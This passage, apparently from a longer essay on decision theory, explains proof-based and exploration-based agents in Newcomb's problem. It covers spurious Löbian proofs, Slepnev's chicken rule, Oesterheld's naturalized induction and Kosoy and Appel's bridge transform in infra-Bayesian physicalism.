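Vladimir Nesov, who developed these ideas with Slepnev and Dai, answered part of this objection by removing the shared name. Suppose a program called agent1 produces the prediction, agent2 makes the real choice, and the agent knows its own code as agent3. If the agent can prove that agent1 and agent2 return whatever agent3 returns, it can prove the same two conditionals and will still take one box. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) describes such an agent as controlling programs that have no explicit place for its choice.

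This method lets an agent find its instances while avoiding some of the problem of deciding what counts as running an algorithm, because the agent only has to prove that the outputs match. A two-boxer can still deny that a provable match amounts to control, but she can no longer object that someone simply stipulated the match.

It is strange that this works, because the agent is deterministic and so one of the two acts is impossible. This raises Schwarz's worry that everything follows from an impossible supposition, in which case the agent might prove that two-boxing pays a billion dollars. Slepnev explains that an agent that found such a proof would take both boxes, which would make the supposition true and the proven conclusion false. If arithmetic is consistent, this can't happen, so while the agent is still deciding, it can't find a proof that it won't take both boxes.

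### Taking five dollars instead of ten

A slightly different agent can reason its way to a bad choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent searches for a proof that taking $5 pays more than taking $10. It takes $5 if it finds one and $10 otherwise. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof, even though none should exist.

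The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing". Suppose P is provable. The agent will then find the proof and take $5. The first half of P is true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take $10, and logicians count a conditional with a false "if" clause as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the agent finds that proof and takes $5.

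The same trap exists in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent takes one box unless it finds a proof that taking both pays more, and let P be "taking both pays $1,000, and taking one pays nothing". By the same argument, P is provable, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. It has proved that the opaque box would have been empty if it had taken only that one, and nothing it later learns about the boxes will contradict this, because it never takes only one.

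Slepnev's first agent avoids the trap by collecting all the proofs it can find before it chooses. It needs enough time to find the natural proof that taking the $10 pays $10, and the right time limit depends on the world program. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev shows how an agent could go wrong by using a reasonable shortcut, which is to look first at acts likely to have short proofs. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof becomes much longer because it has to follow that calculation. The misleading proof can skip the calculation, since in that proof the agent never takes the $10. This agent may therefore find the misleading proof first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of nothing, the agent might take the $5 for the same bad reason, but it would be the right choice.

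Checking the agent's beliefs for truth doesn't solve the problem. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined an agent that relies on probabilities for such conditionals instead of proofs. Act 1 would really yield 1,000 and act 2 would yield 5, but the agent is 99% confident that if it does act 1, it will get 1. It therefore chooses act 2 and gets 5. Its conditional belief about act 1 then counts as true, because it didn't do act 1. A mathematical intuition subroutine could therefore give an agent only true beliefs and still lead it to the worse act every time.

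### An agent that defies its own predictions

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes a way to block these misleading proofs, which he found with Nesov. The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that the agent won't do some act. If so, the agent immediately does that act, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for each act and does the one with the highest payoff.

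In Newcomb's problem, the system proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it also proved that one-boxing pays $42, it would follow that the agent doesn't one-box, because one-boxing can't pay both amounts. By the first rule, the agent would then one-box, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only true statements, each act has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent one-boxes.

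To check every possible proof, this agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Later versions in a logic of provability get the same result without an oracle or the rule about defying predictions. The agent still isn't told where its copies are, and Slepnev says it has to find them. If someone rewrites the world program in a scrambled form, the agent will still choose correctly as long as its formal system can prove the two versions are equivalent.

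That condition is hard to meet outside mathematics. One commenter noted that none of the proofs work unless the agent can verify that the predictor's copy matches the agent's own program, which amounts to treating the two as the same subroutine. Nesov had hoped that the construction would also give a general account of what would happen if an agent acted differently. He later found this less interesting than expected, because replacing the agent throughout a world requires first finding all its instances.

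An agent that relies on proofs of equivalence also can't use a match that is only probable. A human chooser cannot prove that a predictor who is right 99% of the time will match her, since sometimes he doesn't. When some act has no provable payoff, Slepnev tells the agent to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". Soares and Fallenstein discuss proof search and the diagrams that functional decision theorists use as two attempts to reason about what would follow from an impossible choice. Proof search can discover links that somebody would have to draw in a diagram, but it can't include uncertain links as a diagram can.

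### Learning by experiment

An agent that can't prove what varies with its choices might try to find out by occasionally acting at random and observing what happens. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this method, called epsilon-exploration. Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore, because otherwise it could treat those occasions as special cases and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

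But this unpredictability causes a new problem when someone else is predicting the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants a guard who doesn't steal. A single random theft might go unpunished, since nobody could have foreseen it and it is weak evidence of the agent's character. An agent that concluded from this experiment that stealing is worthwhile would be wrong, because the interviewer would notice a consistent tendency to steal.

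In Newcomb's problem, exploration leads an agent to take both boxes if the predictor can forecast what the agent usually does but not its random experiments. An agent that usually takes both boxes will find the opaque box empty whenever it experiments with taking one, and an agent that usually takes one will get $1,001,000 whenever it experiments with taking both. In each case the agent would conclude from its experiments that taking both boxes adds $1,000, as a follower of CDT already believes. In Carlsmith's imagined practice rounds, the chooser would conclude the opposite because the predictor foresaw the experiments too.

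A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post proposed that, instead of actually exploring, the agent could assume that each of its instances has a small chance of malfunctioning and acting at random. If the instances malfunction together, the predictor's copy takes one box whenever the real agent does, and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. If they malfunction independently, the agent can learn nothing about the copy from its own random act, and taking both boxes is always better by $1,000. Slepnev objected that the method needs the instances to malfunction together, which isn't realistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent would also have to know which systems were its copies before it could assume that they malfunctioned together.

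Demski and Garrabrant think such problems look easier from outside than they are. When we describe a decision problem and ask how various agents would do in it, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and they call making that division "most of the work". Newcomb's problem is harder because several parts of the world roughly resemble the agent.

### Finding oneself in a model of the world

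The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that followers of CDT and EDT can't leave this work to functional decision theorists. Both theories require an agent to update on what it observes. To do so, an agent that is part of the physical world has to work out which possible worlds contain something making the same observations. Researchers call this problem naturalized induction.

Oesterheld begins with an easy case in which an agent considers five models of the world equally likely. Two contain no agents, and a third contains none that makes the agent's current observation. The agent rules these out and assigns probability 1/2 to each of the other two. If the only agent making the observation acts one way in the fourth model and another way in the fifth, an evidential reasoner can treat its choice as settling which of the two worlds is real.

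This assumes that the agent can recognise observers in a physical model. Its observation might be a string of numbers, while the model contains only particles and fields, so the agent needs a rule connecting the two. Oesterheld gives two examples in which the right action depends on the rule. In the first, two similar agents with the same aims each have a button. Pressing the first agent's button produces 1 unit of value, and pressing the second's produces −50. You know that the first agent is an instance of you. In the second, the same two agents live in two possible worlds, only one of which is real.

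The table shows what pressing is worth compared with not pressing, if the agents' choices match and you consider the available possibilities equally likely.

| | The second agent might be you | The second agent couldn't be you |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents in one world, CDT | −24.5 | +1 |
| Two agents in one world, EDT | −49 | −49 |
| One agent in each of two worlds, either theory | −24.5 | +1 |

When both agents exist, an evidential reasoner doesn't need to ask whether the other agent could be an instance of her, because the correlation between them is enough, but she can't ignore this question when only one of the worlds is real. If the agent in the second world couldn't be her, her own existence shows that the first world is real, and pressing is safe. If it could be her, the second world remains possible and pressing is a serious mistake. So she can apply EDT without a list of her instances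 once she has the right probabilities, but she may need to recognise possible instances to get those probabilities.

Oesterheld doubts that this problem has a solution, because he suspects, as MacAskill does, that there is no objective fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He considers defining a process as running a program to the extent that their outputs correlate. But two methods of sorting a list always give the same result while working in quite different ways, and if they had experiences, those might differ too. Correlation seems to him suitable for making decisions but not for locating one's experiences.

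In his alternative, the agent pretends to be an imaginary, non-physical entity that exists alongside every possible world, and acts on the correlations between this entity's choice and events in each world. The agent then never has to decide whether a world contains it, but it also never learns anything from the fact that it exists. In the example with two worlds, it refuses to press the button even if the second world plainly contains no instance of it. Oesterheld finds this counterintuitive and isn't sure what to make of the proposal. Readers pointed out that updateless decision theory already avoids the question of which worlds contain the agent in much the same way.

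A follower of CDT can't use this solution, because an imaginary entity causes nothing. She still has to recognise the physical systems that she might be.

### A test for which programs a universe runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a 2021 paper by the AI researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, proposed a formal test of whether a universe runs a given program. Kosoy and Appel were dissatisfied with agents that describe the world from their own point of view and add special rules to say which physical facts are their observations. Such an agent may consider "physics changes when my camera goes black" a fairly simple hypothesis. In physical terms, the hypothesis would be extremely contrived, because covering a camera with a towel has no fundamental significance.

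Their agent starts instead with a list of programs, including its own, and a set of possible physical states. A hypothesis specifies which combinations of program outputs and physical states are possible. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which outputs can be inferred from the physical state. Suppose we change a program's output in our description of the world but keep the physical state the same. If the hypothesis still allows the result, the physical state is compatible with both outputs, and the universe may not be running the program. If the hypothesis rules out the result, the physical state contains information about the output.

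The predictor's lamp from the earlier example illustrates the simplest case, with one program and two possible outputs. The figures give the chance of each colour, and the description covers only the lamp.

| | Lamp is red | Lamp is green |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser's program returns "one box" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The chooser's program returns "both boxes" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Overlap (the smaller figure) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

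The overlaps add up to 0.3, the largest share of cases in which the lamp's colour could be the same whatever the program returned. In the other 0.7, the colour reveals the output. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program isn't running can't exceed the total overlap.

For Putnam's rock the overlap is 1, so we need not say that it runs the program. The test also allows for degrees. With two colours, one minus the overlap equals d, the amount by which the program's output changes the chance of a red lamp. If d is 0.7 and the box is filled exactly when the lamp is red, one-boxing is worth $699,000 more than two-boxing.

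Under this test, even a predictor's written proof that the chooser will take one box would count as running her program, because it would reveal the output as well as a simulation would. The chooser therefore can't use the test to find out where she might be having experiences.

However, the overlap comes from the hypothesis. To apply the test, a person facing a predictor would first need to know how likely each colour was for each output, and those are the figures she was trying to find. Kosoy and Appel expect an agent to learn from experience which hypothesis is right, favouring simple ones, but they had not yet proved how well it would learn.

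### Leaving one's own output open

Ordinary probabilities don't work well in this theory. If an agent is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, no other answer is compatible with its beliefs, so every physical state trivially "reveals" the answer and every universe counts as calculating 2 + 2. The same happens with more complicated programs, so the test would imply that more or less every program is always running.

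Kosoy and Appel therefore let the agent assign no probabilities to some outputs. They represent its beliefs by a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. The agent also assigns no probabilities to its own output, so that it can consider what would happen if it acted differently. The rule about defying predictions served a similar purpose in Slepnev's agent.

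Kosoy and Appel think an agent has to trust its memory to learn anything, so their agent takes responsibility for its output after a series of events only if the universe really ran it at each earlier stage of that series. An updateless agent would also choose as though it were responsible for an instance that someone ran with invented memories.

Kosoy and Appel also ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs a universe runs, and they see a hint that there may be. The answer seems to depend on the agent, because the test counts any mathematical fact included in a hypothesis as physically revealed, and the hypothesis is only the agent's opinion. But the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned the fact, its own physical state records it, and a second agent who understood the first would have to agree. They leave it to later work to prove that different agents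 would agree.

### The price of the test

The bridge transform can show that a universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at any object might reveal fine details that depend on some further computation. So the rock may run the one-boxer's algorithm, although we have no evidence that it does.

This one-sidedness restricts what the agent can care about. Suppose it wanted a painful computation not to happen. It could never rule out that the computation was running somewhere in the unexamined details, and because it judges by the worst case, it would have to assume so whatever it did. Its wish would then not affect its choices. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the agent's values have to be monotonic, meaning that running more computations can never make things worse by those values.

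Under this definition, a selfish agent does as well as its best-off copy. It follows, oddly, that death must be at least as bad as anything else that could happen to the agent, and that an additional copy can never be bad news. Dr. Evil would therefore ignore the threat to torture his duplicate, as long as the original could carry out his plan and enjoy the results. Elga's argument that Dr. Evil should worry about being the duplicate would fail, because one happy instance is enough.

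Kosoy and Appel admit that people's values don't seem to be monotonic, since we can imagine worlds that would be worse than nothing. They suggest that perfect physicalists might have to accept monotonic values even though humans don't, or that something might be wrong with the theory. They could remove the restriction by keeping only the cases in which as little as possible is running, but a more detailed description of the world could then make the agent less certain about what is running, which they want to rule out.

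A later version of the theory gives new definitions that don't require monotonic values. An agent using this version could care about a duplicate's suffering and act to prevent it. The agent would still have to learn how the world varies with its program's output, because the new definitions affect what it can value but not where its hypotheses come from.
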